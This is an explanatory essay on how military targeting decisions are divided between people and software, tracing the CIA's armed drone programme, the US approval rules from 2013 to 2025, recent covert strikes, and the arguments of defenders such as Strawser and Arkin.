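# Who decides to strike: machines in military targeting and the CIA's armed drones

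## What a targeting decision consists of, and which parts a machine can take over

Military targeting is the work of choosing whom or what to attack, and with which weapon. For most of history, people collected the reports, picked the targets, weighed the danger to bystanders and fired. Armed drones and targeting software complicate this. Since 2002 the United States has killed suspected militants with drones whose crews sit far from the aircraft, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) carried out many of those strikes in secret. In recent wars, armed forces have also used software that sifts intelligence and suggests targets, such as Maven in the United States and Lavender in Israel. Critics say such software changes who is acting when a strike takes place. Others say that people still decide and only have better tools.

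A targeting decision is a chain of choices, from proposing a target to releasing a weapon, and different people or machines can make each one. Both sides tend to speak of "the decision" to strike as if it were one event.

### The steps of a strike

US forces follow a manual on targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), written for operations in which several services fight under one commander. It has six phases, which can overlap. The CIA is not among the bodies to which the manual applies, but the work that any careful strike requires is much the same. In plain terms it comes to seven steps:

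1. Someone proposes a target. In the US system the land, sea, air and other components of the force do this, working from priorities that the commander has already issued. They have to explain what the target does for the enemy and what an attack on it would achieve.
2. Analysts and sensor operators identify the target. They find it, fix its position and keep track of it.
3. Intelligence staff check the evidence. They ask, for instance, whether a building that was a barracks last month is still a barracks.
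4. A military lawyer advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, while civil affairs staff point out civilians and protected sites nearby. Planners estimate how much civilian harm the attack would cause.
5. The commander, or an officer to whom the commander has delegated the power, approves the target and its place on a ranked list.
6. A unit plans the mission, and a crew releases the weapon.
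7. Analysts assess what the strike did, and planners use their findings in the next round.

Van Hoofstat (2017) showed a sample target sheet in a talk on targeting. The target is a headquarters, and the stated purpose is to weaken a force that was attacking civilians in Tripoli. The intelligence comes from human sources and intercepted signals, and the weapon is a Mk-82, a 500-pound bomb. The estimate of collateral damage (harm to civilians and civilian property) is level 5, at which planners must estimate casualties. The entry reads "D:250, N:12", apparently the expected casualties by day and by night, and is followed by the restriction "Night time attack only". If that reading is right, choosing to attack at night cut the expected casualties by about 95%, and anyone who looked only at the moment of release would miss that choice.

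The time available limits how thoroughly people can do all this. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish deliberate targeting, in which staff plan attacks on known targets, from dynamic targeting, in which they respond to targets that turn up during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours. In dynamic targeting, someone must still identify the target and consider the civilians around it, but in less time.

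Blanchard and Bruun (2025) offer a simpler model in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. It divides the cycle into four phases: setting goals, developing targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. They note that force occurs in the third phase, but the decision to use it can originate in any of the first three. So knowing who fired may do little to identify who chose the target.

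### The three legal duties

Anyone who plans or carries out an attack in an armed conflict has three main duties under international humanitarian law, the law governing how parties fight. Distinction requires directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires doing everything feasible to avoid or reduce that harm, including verifying the target and choosing the weapon and timing with civilians in mind. Blanchard and Bruun trace these duties to customary law and to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, chiefly Articles 48, 51, 52 and 57.

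In its targeting doctrine, NATO (2016) told planners to choose the target with the least risk of collateral damage when several offer a similar advantage. The United States entered a reservation to that passage as drafted.

Software can help with all three duties, since a targeter must take account of the available information and software can search more of it than a person can. In its observations at the front of *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, its report on computing in military decisions, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts computer estimates as an aid. But it holds that people must judge for themselves whether an attack is lawful, and that technical indicators cannot replace that judgement. For the target sheet, a program could produce the figure of 12 casualties, but sensor readings cannot settle whether 12 is excessive given what the headquarters is worth,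 because that is a question of value.

### Distance, advice and autonomy

Debate about "killer drones" often mixes up three things: how far the crew is from the weapon, whether software advises them, and whether the weapon picks its own targets.

The CIA's Predator and the larger Reaper that followed it were remotely piloted drones, with no crew on board. People flew them and fired their weapons from a distance. Their Hellfire missiles typically homed in on a laser spot that a crew member held on the target. The Department of Defense's rules on autonomy, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), exclude munitions that an operator guides manually, and give laser-guided munitions as an example. The record of the CIA's strikes is therefore evidence about killing from far away and, where analysts picked out people by patterns in data, about that way of choosing targets, but not about weapons that act alone.

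A decision-support system is software that sorts information, proposes or ranks targets, or suggests weapons, and leaves approval to a person. Such tools are older than modern AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed by a fixed formula. The same input always gives the same output, and a user can check the calculation. Machine-learning systems, by contrast, estimate how closely a new case matches the many examples they were trained on. As an illustration, the ICRC describes a system that reports with 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank and recommends long-range artillery against it. The user receives both in one message and may not be able to tell how the software arrived at either.

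Decision-support software can be used at almost any step of a strike. According to Blanchard and Bruun, using AI to set overall goals is still more an aspiration than a practice, but armed forces reportedly already use it to draw up target lists. One method compares a person's habits with those of people already under suspicion and flags a resemblance. Other systems track a target's location, match weapons to targets or help assess the damage afterwards. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that the word "support" implies that the software strengthens the human role, when in some uses it appears to weaken it.

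Under the Pentagon's definition, which Just Security quotes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Such a weapon does not need AI. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy enemy radars on its own, arguably met the definition in the early 1990s, and some writers count landmines. A more recent case is the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to hit) that Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous.

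The practical difference between advice and autonomy is what happens after a mistake. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something stops it, while the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun add that the legal assessment also comes at a different time. The user of an autonomous weapon makes it before switching the weapon on and has to hope that it still holds when the weapon reaches a target, whereas the user of a decision-support system makes it after seeing the software's output.

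There is a lot of middle ground between the two. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It calls a weapon operator-supervised if the weapon can select and attack targets itself while a person watches and can step in. A single machine can move between these classes. The American Patriot air-defence system leaves the engagement to its operator in manual mode but engages without one in auto-fire mode. Just Security describes the Altius drone, made by the US company Anduril, as capable of carrying out a whole mission by itself, though the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision on each target. In both examples, the setting and the orders determine the class at least as much as the hardware does.

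It is also unclear how tightly an operator must define a "specific group". Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks that a scout spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones hunt for them one by one, it is doubtful whether the officer who approved the attack on the formation also chose those individual tanks as targets.

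The phrase "human in the loop" does not settle such cases. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, objects that it implies continuous human supervision, which even conventional weapons lack, and argues for asking what judgement people exercised before launch. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole software-run sequence from finding a target to hitting it as a weapon system, rather than looking only at the single weapon. It also reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states agreed in November 2026 to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons but gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

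Distance, advice and autonomy can also occur together. A crew can fly a drone from another continent to strike a person whom software flagged as a possible target. A machine may have done most of the target selection even though the aircraft is not autonomous.

### A test for how far a decision has moved

A decision is transferred to a machine to the degree that the outcome depends on the machine's output rather than on what a person adds. The transfer ranges from none, where software only stores what analysts have found, to nearly complete, where a person approves whatever appears on the screen. Blanchard and Bruun describe the far end as a decision-support system working as a de facto autonomous weapon, with an operator whose oversight is nominal. To place a real system on this scale, it helps to ask how often people reject wrong proposals, who draws up the list they choose from, and who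 sets the threshold at which the software counts someone as a target.

The rate of rejection matters, as an invented example shows. Software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer examines each one. For simplicity, the reviewer never rejects a correct target. If N is the number of proposals, e the share that are wrong, and c the share of errors the reviewer catches, the number of wrongful strikes is N × e × (1 − c), or 100 × (1 − c) in this example.

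| Reviewer | Wrong proposals caught | Strikes approved | Wrongful strikes | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of errors | 90 | 910 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Catches 5% of errors | 5 | 995 | 95 | 9.5% |
| No review | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

A human "approved" every strike in the first two rows. But removing the second reviewer would raise the number of wrongful strikes only from 95 to 100, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the software.

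A reviewer's approval rate is a poor measure of how many errors the reviewer catches. If only one proposal in 100 is wrong, a flawless reviewer approves 99%, but a reviewer who barely looks may approve 99% too. Telling them apart requires knowing which proposals were wrong, either from a later investigation or by planting known errors among the real cases. A high catch rate can also mislead if the reviewer rejects many good proposals. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, a reviewer who rejects nine in ten at random would catch about 90 of the errors but also reject about 810 of the 900 correct targets. About 10 of the 100 approved strikes would be wrong, the same proportion as with no review.

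Errors are harder to catch when one system does several steps at once. The ICRC warns of a "rubber stamp" trap, in which software merges analyses that separate people used to perform into a single output that the user can only accept or refuse. When people did these steps separately, someone checking the intelligence or a lawyer might have rejected a doubtful identification. Once the steps are merged, the user can only decide whether to trust the system, and the more steps it covers, the harder it is to make that decision well.

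The list matters because a reviewer can remove names from it but seldom sees what is missing. Blanchard and Bruun note that software that ranks targets influences which ones the user sees and focuses on. People still make the selection when officers compile a list from their own sources and a program only sorts it. But if a program searches a whole population's records and returns a list, the reviewer has no part in choosing who is included and who is left out.

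Software of this kind commonly gives each candidate a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score makes a target. That threshold can affect the outcome more than the review does. Suppose that in the invented case a commander wants more targets and lowers the threshold, so that the software now proposes 3,000, of which 900 are wrong. The more careful reviewer still catches 90% of errors, but that now lets through 90 wrongful strikes instead of 10. With the reviewer who catches 5%, the figure is 855. The commander caused the rise by lowering the threshold, a decision separate from the approval of any single target. Engineers may make similar choices long before a war, when they decide which kinds of target a system should recognise. A reviewer who catches few errors therefore has little influence on the outcome, but other people may still have influenced it through these earlier choices.

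## How the CIA came to use armed drones, and who approved the strikes

*Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011) recounts how the US Air Force, not the CIA, developed the armed drone. The Predator first flew in 1994 as a slow propeller aircraft, lighter than a small car, and commanders used it almost entirely for its live video. In the Kosovo war of 1999, its operators could see Serbian tanks but could guide pilots to them only by describing the surroundings aloud. The Air Force therefore had a laser designator fitted so that the drone could mark targets for other aircraft. On 21 June 2000, General John Jumper ordered his engineers to arm the Predator with the Hellfire, an anti-tank missile carried by Army helicopters. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*, this could cost as little as $485,000. Government lawyers had to decide whether the armed drone would count as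 a ground-launched cruise missile under a 1987 arms treaty.

The CIA wanted armed drones because it was hunting Osama bin Laden, whose organisation, al-Qaeda, had bombed two US embassies in East Africa in 1998. In the autumn of 2000 the operators of unarmed Predators twice thought they had him in view, but officials could not organise a strike in time. A Predator carrying a missile could have both found and attacked him.

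The first shot in combat came on 7 October 2001, the opening night of the war in Afghanistan. A crew in a control station in the car park of CIA headquarters in Virginia had used the drone to follow the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, from his home to a compound in the countryside. The missile destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men, whom officials took to be his bodyguards. The drone was flying a CIA mission, but Whittle writes that General Tommy Franks, the military commander of the war, ordered the shot.

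### From Yemen to Pakistan

On 3 November 2002 a CIA Predator flying from Djibouti hit a car in Yemen's Marib province and killed six men. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from air strikes, describes the strike as the first known US drone assassination outside a conventional battlefield. The intended target was Qa'id Salim Sinan al-Harithi, whom US officials linked to the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole in 2000. A US citizen, Kamal Darwish, was also in the car.

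Accounts differ on who gave the final order. Lieutenant General Michael DeLong, then deputy head of US Central Command, later said that he watched the video in Florida while the CIA's director, George Tenet, told him by telephone which vehicle to hit. Tenet asked whether he would make the call, and DeLong gave the order in the words that became the title of Airwars' *'OK, fine. Shoot him.'* (2012). At the time, the Pentagon told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that the military was not involved. DeLong's version seems more likely, because he was describing his own part and officials had reason to deny a secret operation, but it rests on his memory alone. By his account, the crew fired only after he and Tenet had settled on the vehicle.

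President George W. Bush did not have to approve the strike on the car in Marib himself, because he had already given the CIA that power. He later wrote that Tenet had asked for the agency to be able to kill or capture al-Qaeda operatives without presidential approval each time, and that he had agreed.

The secrecy ended within two days, when a senior Pentagon official praised the operation on television, and a Yemeni official complained that Washington lacked discretion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The intrigue behind the drone strike*. The State Department had to explain why it still opposed Israel's targeted killings of Palestinians. Its spokesman told reporters that its reasons did not necessarily apply elsewhere, CBS News reported.

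The next covert drone strike took place in Pakistan in June 2004, and another followed 11 months later. Strikes there stayed sporadic until the last year of Bush's presidency, then increased quickly. The New America Foundation, a research institute, counted 36 strikes in Pakistan in 2008 and 122 in 2010. Those figures appear in a Washington Post series from October 2012, which the ACLU (2012), a civil liberties group, submitted to a federal appeals court.

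President Barack Obama and John Brennan, his counterterrorism adviser, eventually decided that the programme was getting out of hand, according to the Post. Senior targets were harder to find, accusations of civilian deaths were rising, and many strikes hit men whom the Pakistanis called mere foot soldiers. Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, relayed a question from Pakistan's army chief, who had asked how the United States could still be working through a "top 20" list after hundreds of strikes. By late 2012 the list for Pakistan had fallen from as many as two dozen al-Qaeda names to fewer than ten, and the CIA was aiming many of its strikes at the Haqqani network, an Afghan militant group. Strikes became less frequent over the following years, and the last recorded ones in Pakistan were in 2018.

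### Why the CIA, and what "covert" changes

Pakistan refused to let the US military operate on its soil but tolerated attacks by the CIA, whose role neither government had to admit. Brennan wanted the CIA to return to intelligence work and leave killing to the armed forces, but the Post reported that officials thought transferring the strikes in Pakistan to the military would be too complicated and would probably damage a programme they considered successful.

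A covert action is an operation in which the government intends its role to stay unacknowledged. Under the National Security Act, the president must approve it in a written "finding" and keep the intelligence committees of Congress informed, normally before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit that notice to eight congressional leaders. A finding can authorise a whole programme, so the law does not require the president to approve each strike. The Act also exempts "traditional military activities" from these requirements, which is one reason the same drone and missile can come under different rules depending on who is in charge of them.

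A few legislators can therefore learn about a covert strike while the public gets no official account of it. In the lawsuit for which the ACLU collected the articles, the CIA would not confirm that it had a drone programme, although senior officials were describing it to reporters. Human Rights Watch objected in the same period that the government had given no clear account of civilian deaths. The government published no list of strikes that outsiders could use to check its claims.

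The Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC) carried out the military's secret strikes. It runs the most sensitive commando missions, including the raid that killed bin Laden in 2011. JSOC is part of the Department of Defense, and the defence committees of Congress oversee it rather than the intelligence committees. A 2013 law required the Pentagon to explain to the defence committees how it chose people to kill or capture outside Afghanistan, which it did in its *Report on Process of Determining Targets of Lethal or Capture Operations*. This requirement covered only operations by the armed forces. Brennan's case for the military rested partly on the greater transparency the law requires of it.

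In practice the two programmes looked much alike. Both were secret, and the CIA and JSOC kept separate but overlapping lists of people to kill. In Yemen the military attacked with piloted aircraft and drones flown from Djibouti, while the CIA flew its own drones from a new base on the Arabian Peninsula. People on the ground could seldom tell whether the CIA or the military had carried out a strike.

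### How a name became a target

The fullest public information about the approval process dates from Obama's presidency. It comes from the Post's 2012 reporting and the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), guidance the government released with redactions in 2016. In these documents, "direct action" means killing or capturing.

The process began with a nomination. In 2012 the White House set the criteria, such as al-Qaeda operatives in Yemen who were plotting against Americans in the capital. Analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which pools intelligence from across the government, then searched their databases for people who met them. Under the 2013 guidance, several departments could suggest a person, but only an "operating agency" could formally nominate one to be killed. The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases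 Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) identifies the operating agencies as the CIA and the Defense Department. The nominating agency had to write a profile of the person that included gaps and contradictions in the intelligence.

The database behind the nominations was the "disposition matrix", which the NCTC developed to join up the separate lists. It held suspects' biographies, locations and known associates, together with plans for dealing with each of them. A former official told the Post, for example, that if a suspect turned up in Saudi Arabia, the Saudis would arrest him, while in Yemen the United States would kill him or have the Yemenis pick him up. The matrix was therefore broader than a kill list, and being in it did not amount to approval for a strike. Officials disagreed about whether it was in use, since some thought it too cumbersome. They said it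 stored and organised what analysts knew, and did not describe it as scoring people or choosing whom to add.

The nominating agency's general counsel then had to confirm that the person was a lawful target, and the National Security Council's legal adviser reviewed that conclusion with the Justice Department. If the suspect was American, the Justice Department had to make its own analysis of whether killing him was constitutional. A drone strike in Yemen had already killed Anwar al-Awlaki, a US-born al-Qaeda cleric, in 2011, and another killed his 16-year-old son a few days later. Two administration officials told the Post that the CIA had carried out both strikes. One called the second an outrageous mistake and said the target had been a man sitting next to the boy.

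The file then went to the deputy heads of the main departments, among them State, Defense, Justice and the CIA. They had to consider whether the evidence met the standard, what information cast doubt on the case, whether something short of killing would reduce the threat, and what the person might reveal if captured. In 2012, officials said that objections before a name reached this level were rare. They could have been rare because the analysts were careful or because the reviewers were careless, and it is hard to tell which without knowing how many of the names were wrong.

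Under the 2013 guidance, the head of the nominating agency, such as the CIA director, could give final approval to a name if the other department heads agreed unanimously and the president had received notice. The agency head could not delegate this power. If the department heads disagreed, or the suspect was American, the president decided.

Permission to fire was given separately. The Post reported in 2012 that Obama approved strikes outside Pakistan after Brennan brought him the recommendations. In Pakistan, the CIA director decided when to fire and had standing permission to attack people on an approved list without asking the White House. The reviewers also set criteria for signature strikes, in which the CIA or JSOC attacked unidentified people because of what they were doing.

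The crew, last in the chain, flew the aircraft, watched the target and released the missile, but the target's name, and often the order to fire, came from elsewhere. The 2013 guidance required "near certainty" at the time of the strike that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be hurt, and capture had to be infeasible. What the crew and analysts saw on video that day could therefore still stop an attack that senior officials had approved. Within 48 hours, the agency had to report to the White House how many combatants were killed and any collateral damage. Names on the list were reviewed yearly.

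People made the decision at each of these steps, though not the same people. The White House had the most influence over the list as a whole because it set the criteria. Officials told the Post that the number of targets rose and fell as those criteria changed, and one conceded that the current "Number 4" was probably less capable than the Number 4 of seven years earlier. Loosening the criteria lengthens such a list, as lowering a software threshold does.

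### Four sets of changes in twelve years

Three presidents have written rules for killing terrorism suspects away from the main battlefields, and one set has been in force twice. The rules are policy rather than law, so the president can make exceptions, and someone harmed by a strike cannot sue for a breach of the rules.

The 2013 guidance applied outside "areas of active hostilities", a term that the Obama administration never defined. According to the ACLU's *Trump's Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents' Unchecked License to Kill*, people commonly took the guidance to exclude recognised battlefields such as Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. Elsewhere, the agency could strike a named suspect only if the suspect posed a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, capture was not feasible, and the agency judged that the local government could not or would not deal with the threat.

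In 2017 President Donald Trump replaced the guidance with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). An agency could now submit "operating principles" for a persistent campaign, stating which kinds of target it would attack and who could approve each kind of operation. Once those principles were in place, officials did not have to send every name back to Washington. A proposal also no longer had to distinguish named people from other targets. The near-certainty standard for non-combatants remained, but an agency could propose variations from it.

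President Joe Biden's rules of October 2022, the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, moved approval of named targets to the president. In Local News 8's *New Biden counterterror strategy puts limits on drone use*, an official described this as a return to the policies in place at the end of Obama's term. The memorandum was stricter than the 2013 rules on one point, because those rules let an agency head approve a named target if no top official objected. Under the memorandum, the president's approval of a target normally stayed valid until the next annual review, so an agency could attack that person later under its approved country plan. This is a little looser than Kokotakis (2023) suggests in reporting that drone operators needed the president's permission to strike. Strikes on unnamed people needed a "variance", which the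 president could grant in advance or case by case.

| | Obama, 2013 | Trump, 2017 | Biden, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rules applied | Outside areas of active hostilities | Anywhere abroad | Everywhere except Iraq and Syria |
| Who approved a named person | Agency head if all agreed, otherwise the president | Whoever the approved operating principles specified | The president |
| Risk to non-combatants | Near certainty of no harm | Near certainty of no harm, with variations possible | Near certainty of no harm, with variances possible |
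| First written report afterwards | Within 48 hours | Within 14 days of the operation or campaign ending | Within 48 hours |

Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 30 January 2025, a date confirmed by the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), and restored his own rules of 2017. The news came out a month later, when CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that commanders had more freedom to authorise attacks and that a wider range of people could be targets. Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered the CBS story by posting only "Correct", and gave faster action against fleeting targets as a reason for the change.

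It is harder to establish how far each set of rules bound the CIA. The 2013 guidance covered the CIA as one of the two agencies that carried out strikes, but the public text has many redactions and does not show whether the CIA kept its greater freedom to strike in Pakistan. The Stimson Center's *New US Drone Policy* describes an Obama-era arrangement in which the CIA found suspects and the military struck them. Given the CIA's record in Pakistan, that can be true only of Obama's later years. A critical opinion piece in Common Dreams (2017) noted that Trump had reportedly lifted the limits on CIA strikes by March 2017. Biden's memorandum governed all direct action outside areas of active hostilities, with no visible exception for the CIA. The 2017 rules, in force again since 2025, also apply to every "operating agency", but they let each agency propose its own level of approval. The terms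 of any such arrangement for the CIA are secret.

### Strikes since 2025

In December 2025 the CIA struck a remote dock on the coast of Venezuela with a drone. *CIA carried out drone strike on port facility on Venezuelan coast*, a CNN report by Bertrand, Cohen and Sciutto based on unnamed sources, called it the first known US attack on a target inside the country. The US government believed that a Venezuelan gang, Tren de Aragua, stored drugs there and loaded them onto boats. The dock was empty and nobody died. One source called the strike largely symbolic, because traffickers had many other ports.

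The CIA was again used because of limits on what the military could do. CNN had reported that the armed forces had legal authority to strike suspected traffickers at sea but not on land, while Trump had widened the CIA's powers to act in Latin America, including inside Venezuela. This strike, too, was only partly secret. Trump said in an interview that the United States had knocked out a "big facility", and later that it was a dock area, but he would not say whether the military or the CIA had done it. The CIA declined to comment. The White House's report on uses of force in 2025 lists the military's attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific but has no entry for Venezuela.

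The boat attacks belong to a separate military campaign, which had carried out more than 70 strikes by late October 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people*. The military announces these attacks and has posted video of them, but it has not published the evidence against the crews. A counterterrorism strategy issued in 2026 also moved fighting cartels to the top of the list of official aims, according to WNYC's *Trump's counterterrorism strategy makes targeting drug cartels the top priority*.

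Two later reports link the CIA to attacks in the region, but neither is conclusive. NewsRadio WFLA's *CIA Linked To Strikes On Ecuadorian Boats* (August 2026) relayed a claim that the agency was behind covert attacks on Ecuadorian fishing boats that left eight crew members missing. Survivors described drones watching them and attackers who spoke English. The station labels the item AI-assisted, and US involvement is unconfirmed.

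The other case is an attack at the end of October 2026 on a camp in Venezuela belonging to the National Liberation Army (ELN), a Colombian guerrilla group. US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and his successor was cooperating with Washington. *U.S. Helps Strike Cartel Hotspot Venezuela With Drones* (2026), an article on the partisan site PJ Media, relays two accounts of the attack. In the news agency AFP's account, Venezuela's army attacked with drones and helicopters, and a Venezuelan military source said the CIA and the FBI had helped. In Breitbart's, the US military carried out the drone strikes itself. If AFP's source is right, the CIA may have helped to choose or locate the target without flying any aircraft. Neither government had commented when AFP's account circulated.

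The uncertainty is even greater in Yemen. The Yemen Data Project, which tracks air attacks there, found 21 reports of US drone strikes between January 2025 and March 2026, separate from the open US bombing of the Houthis, the movement that controls much of the country's north-west. DeCamp (2026), in *Suspected US Drone Strike Kills Alleged al-Qaeda Member in Southeast Yemen*, cites that count and adds an attack on 22 September 2026 that killed one man in a vehicle and wounded another, according to a local security source. He notes that Washington has not acknowledged a strike on al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch since 2020. Sterman (2026), in *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?*, also finds reports of renewed strikes despite official denials. The White House's account of force used in Yemen in 2025 covers only the Houthis.

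The 21 entries are unconfirmed reports of strikes. If they are accurate, the silence is to be expected of covert CIA action, but it does not prove that the CIA was responsible, since JSOC has also run secret strikes in Yemen. Because outsiders do not know which agency fired, they cannot tell who approved these attacks or whether anyone in the White House saw the names beforehand.

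## The view that people still decide and machines only help

Supporters of armed drones and of targeting software reject the charge that machines have changed who is acting. They say that a person still approves the strike and that better equipment helps that person choose more carefully. Few dispute that people made the decisions in the CIA's drone strikes, since crews flew the aircraft and officials approved the names, but there is disagreement about whether distance made those people more or less careful. The debate over targeting software is about how much of a check human approval provides.

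### Why distance might allow more care

Brennan (2012) gave the official defence of drone strikes in *The Ethics and Efficacy of the President's Counterterrorism Strategy*, arguing that they were legal, ethical and wise. WAMC's *John Brennan Delivers Speech On Drone Ethics* (2012) describes the speech as the first formal acknowledgement that the United States was carrying out such strikes against al-Qaeda. Brennan said a remote pilot "might actually have a clearer picture of the target and its surroundings" than someone using another weapon. He added that officials had rejected some proposed targets after review and had held back from some strikes to spare civilians, even when that meant trying again another day.

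The reasoning is mostly that drone crews have more time to decide. A pilot flying over hostile ground has limited fuel and may come under fire, so waiting is dangerous. A drone crew can watch a house for hours and lose little by putting off the shot, and other people can watch the same video and object. The philosopher Bradley Strawser, a former Air Force officer, makes a similar point in his 2010 paper "Moral Predators". According to a review on the blog The Other Side of History, he argues that a crew in no danger is less tempted to break the rules, and that officers and lawyers could oversee every decision it makes.

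Video is better at showing that a child has walked into the courtyard than at confirming that the man there is the one the analysts are looking for. Brennan said the intelligence agencies had several ways of confirming identity but declined to describe them. He also spoke only of strikes on "specific" members of al-Qaeda, so his account of the review leaves out signature strikes. A crew that can wait may also choose not to. Brennan called civilian deaths "exceedingly rare", whereas WAMC cited independent estimates in the hundreds.

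### The duty to protect crews

Strawser goes further than saying that drones are permissible. He argues that a state sometimes has a duty to use them:

1. Someone who orders others to do something worthwhile should not expose them to lethal danger unless the danger helps to achieve it.
2. A drone keeps its crew out of danger.
3. The drone is as accurate as a crewed aircraft and as good at sparing civilians.
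4. So if the attack is justified, the commander should send the drone.

If the drone were less accurate, the third premise would be false and the duty would no longer apply, because protecting the crew would put people on the ground at greater risk. Strawser also does not consider the distance new. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes his description of drones as "an extension of a long historical trajectory" of moving fighters away from their enemies.

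The argument compares two ways of making a justified attack, so it cannot show that any particular attack is justified. Strawser accepts this. In UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*, a profile written as he was finishing his doctorate, his examples of justified use are Poland resisting Germany and Kuwait resisting Iraq. He also says that the CIA's use of drones to kill suspects needs questioning, and raises concerns about national sovereignty and due process. His argument therefore supports the CIA's programme much less than it may seem to.

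Critics reply that the danger to crews also did some good, because it discouraged governments from attacking. In *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, McMahan (2012) observes that remote weapons appeal to democratic leaders whose citizens would not accept deaths among their own troops. If so, the choice is often between a drone strike and no strike, rather than between a drone and a crewed aircraft. *Uninhabited aerial vehicles and the asymmetry objection* (2012) argues that once one side faces little enough danger, the justification for war may disappear and leave only some kind of policing. Police normally have to try to arrest a suspect.

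Drones may also protect their crews less fully than the second premise assumes. *Drones Risk and Moral Injury* argues that killing by remote control can do crews lasting moral harm, which weakens the case for drones as a way to avoid risk. It quotes Brandon Bryant, a former Air Force sensor operator, who said he had no fear but had gone through "a soul-crushing experience". His remark supports Strawser on the absence of fear but suggests that the job can harm crews in other ways.

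These objections concern whether people should kill from a distance. They do not imply that the aircraft made the decision, and defenders of drones are right that it did not. Strawser himself objects to drones that would choose their own targets. "You need to have a human agent involved who's morally responsible," he told UConn Today.

### What commanders say about AI

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, applied the same idea to software on 11 March 2026, during Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and when, he said in a video. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports that US forces had by then hit more than 5,500 targets. Cooper said that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. He did not name the tools, though reports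 pointed to Palantir's Maven Smart System and Anthropic's Claude. In April he told reporters that humans were "always in the loop", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026).

He promises that a person will decide, but doesn't say how long that person will have or what they will see. Other officers have tried to develop the argument. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (2026), the retired general Joseph Votel, who held Cooper's post from 2016 to 2019, recalls that his staff left a lot of intelligence unused because they had too few analysts to process it. If software reads that material, the commander decides with more of the evidence. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, draws the line "between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain",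 the military's name for the process of finding and striking a target.

Army Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, who works with AI, gives the most detailed version of this view in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026). "Machines may assist with detection, but they do not inherit command responsibility," he writes. In his account, software sorts and ranks the intelligence, analysts verify it, and lawyers review the proposed strike. Under Army doctrine, a commander makes the final decision and determines how much risk to accept.

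Fecteau tests this view against the case of a US missile that hit a school in Minab on the first day of the war. He thinks outdated intelligence, not AI, was the likely cause, and says that people had checked the target against satellite imagery. If he is right, the strike does not show that software had taken over, though the people who checked the target apparently failed to identify the school.

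### Arkin's case for machines that obey the law

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, defends machines because he thinks the person is often the problem, whereas Brennan and Cooper reassure their listeners that a person is in charge. He wrote in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain". He was writing about autonomous weapons, and the CIA's drones and systems such as Maven are not autonomous weapons.

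In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that future robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it could hold its fire when a target's identity was uncertain. Engineers could build it without anger or panic, and it could combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. It might also avoid scenario fulfilment, the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin thinks this tendency contributed to the American cruiser Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their crimes.

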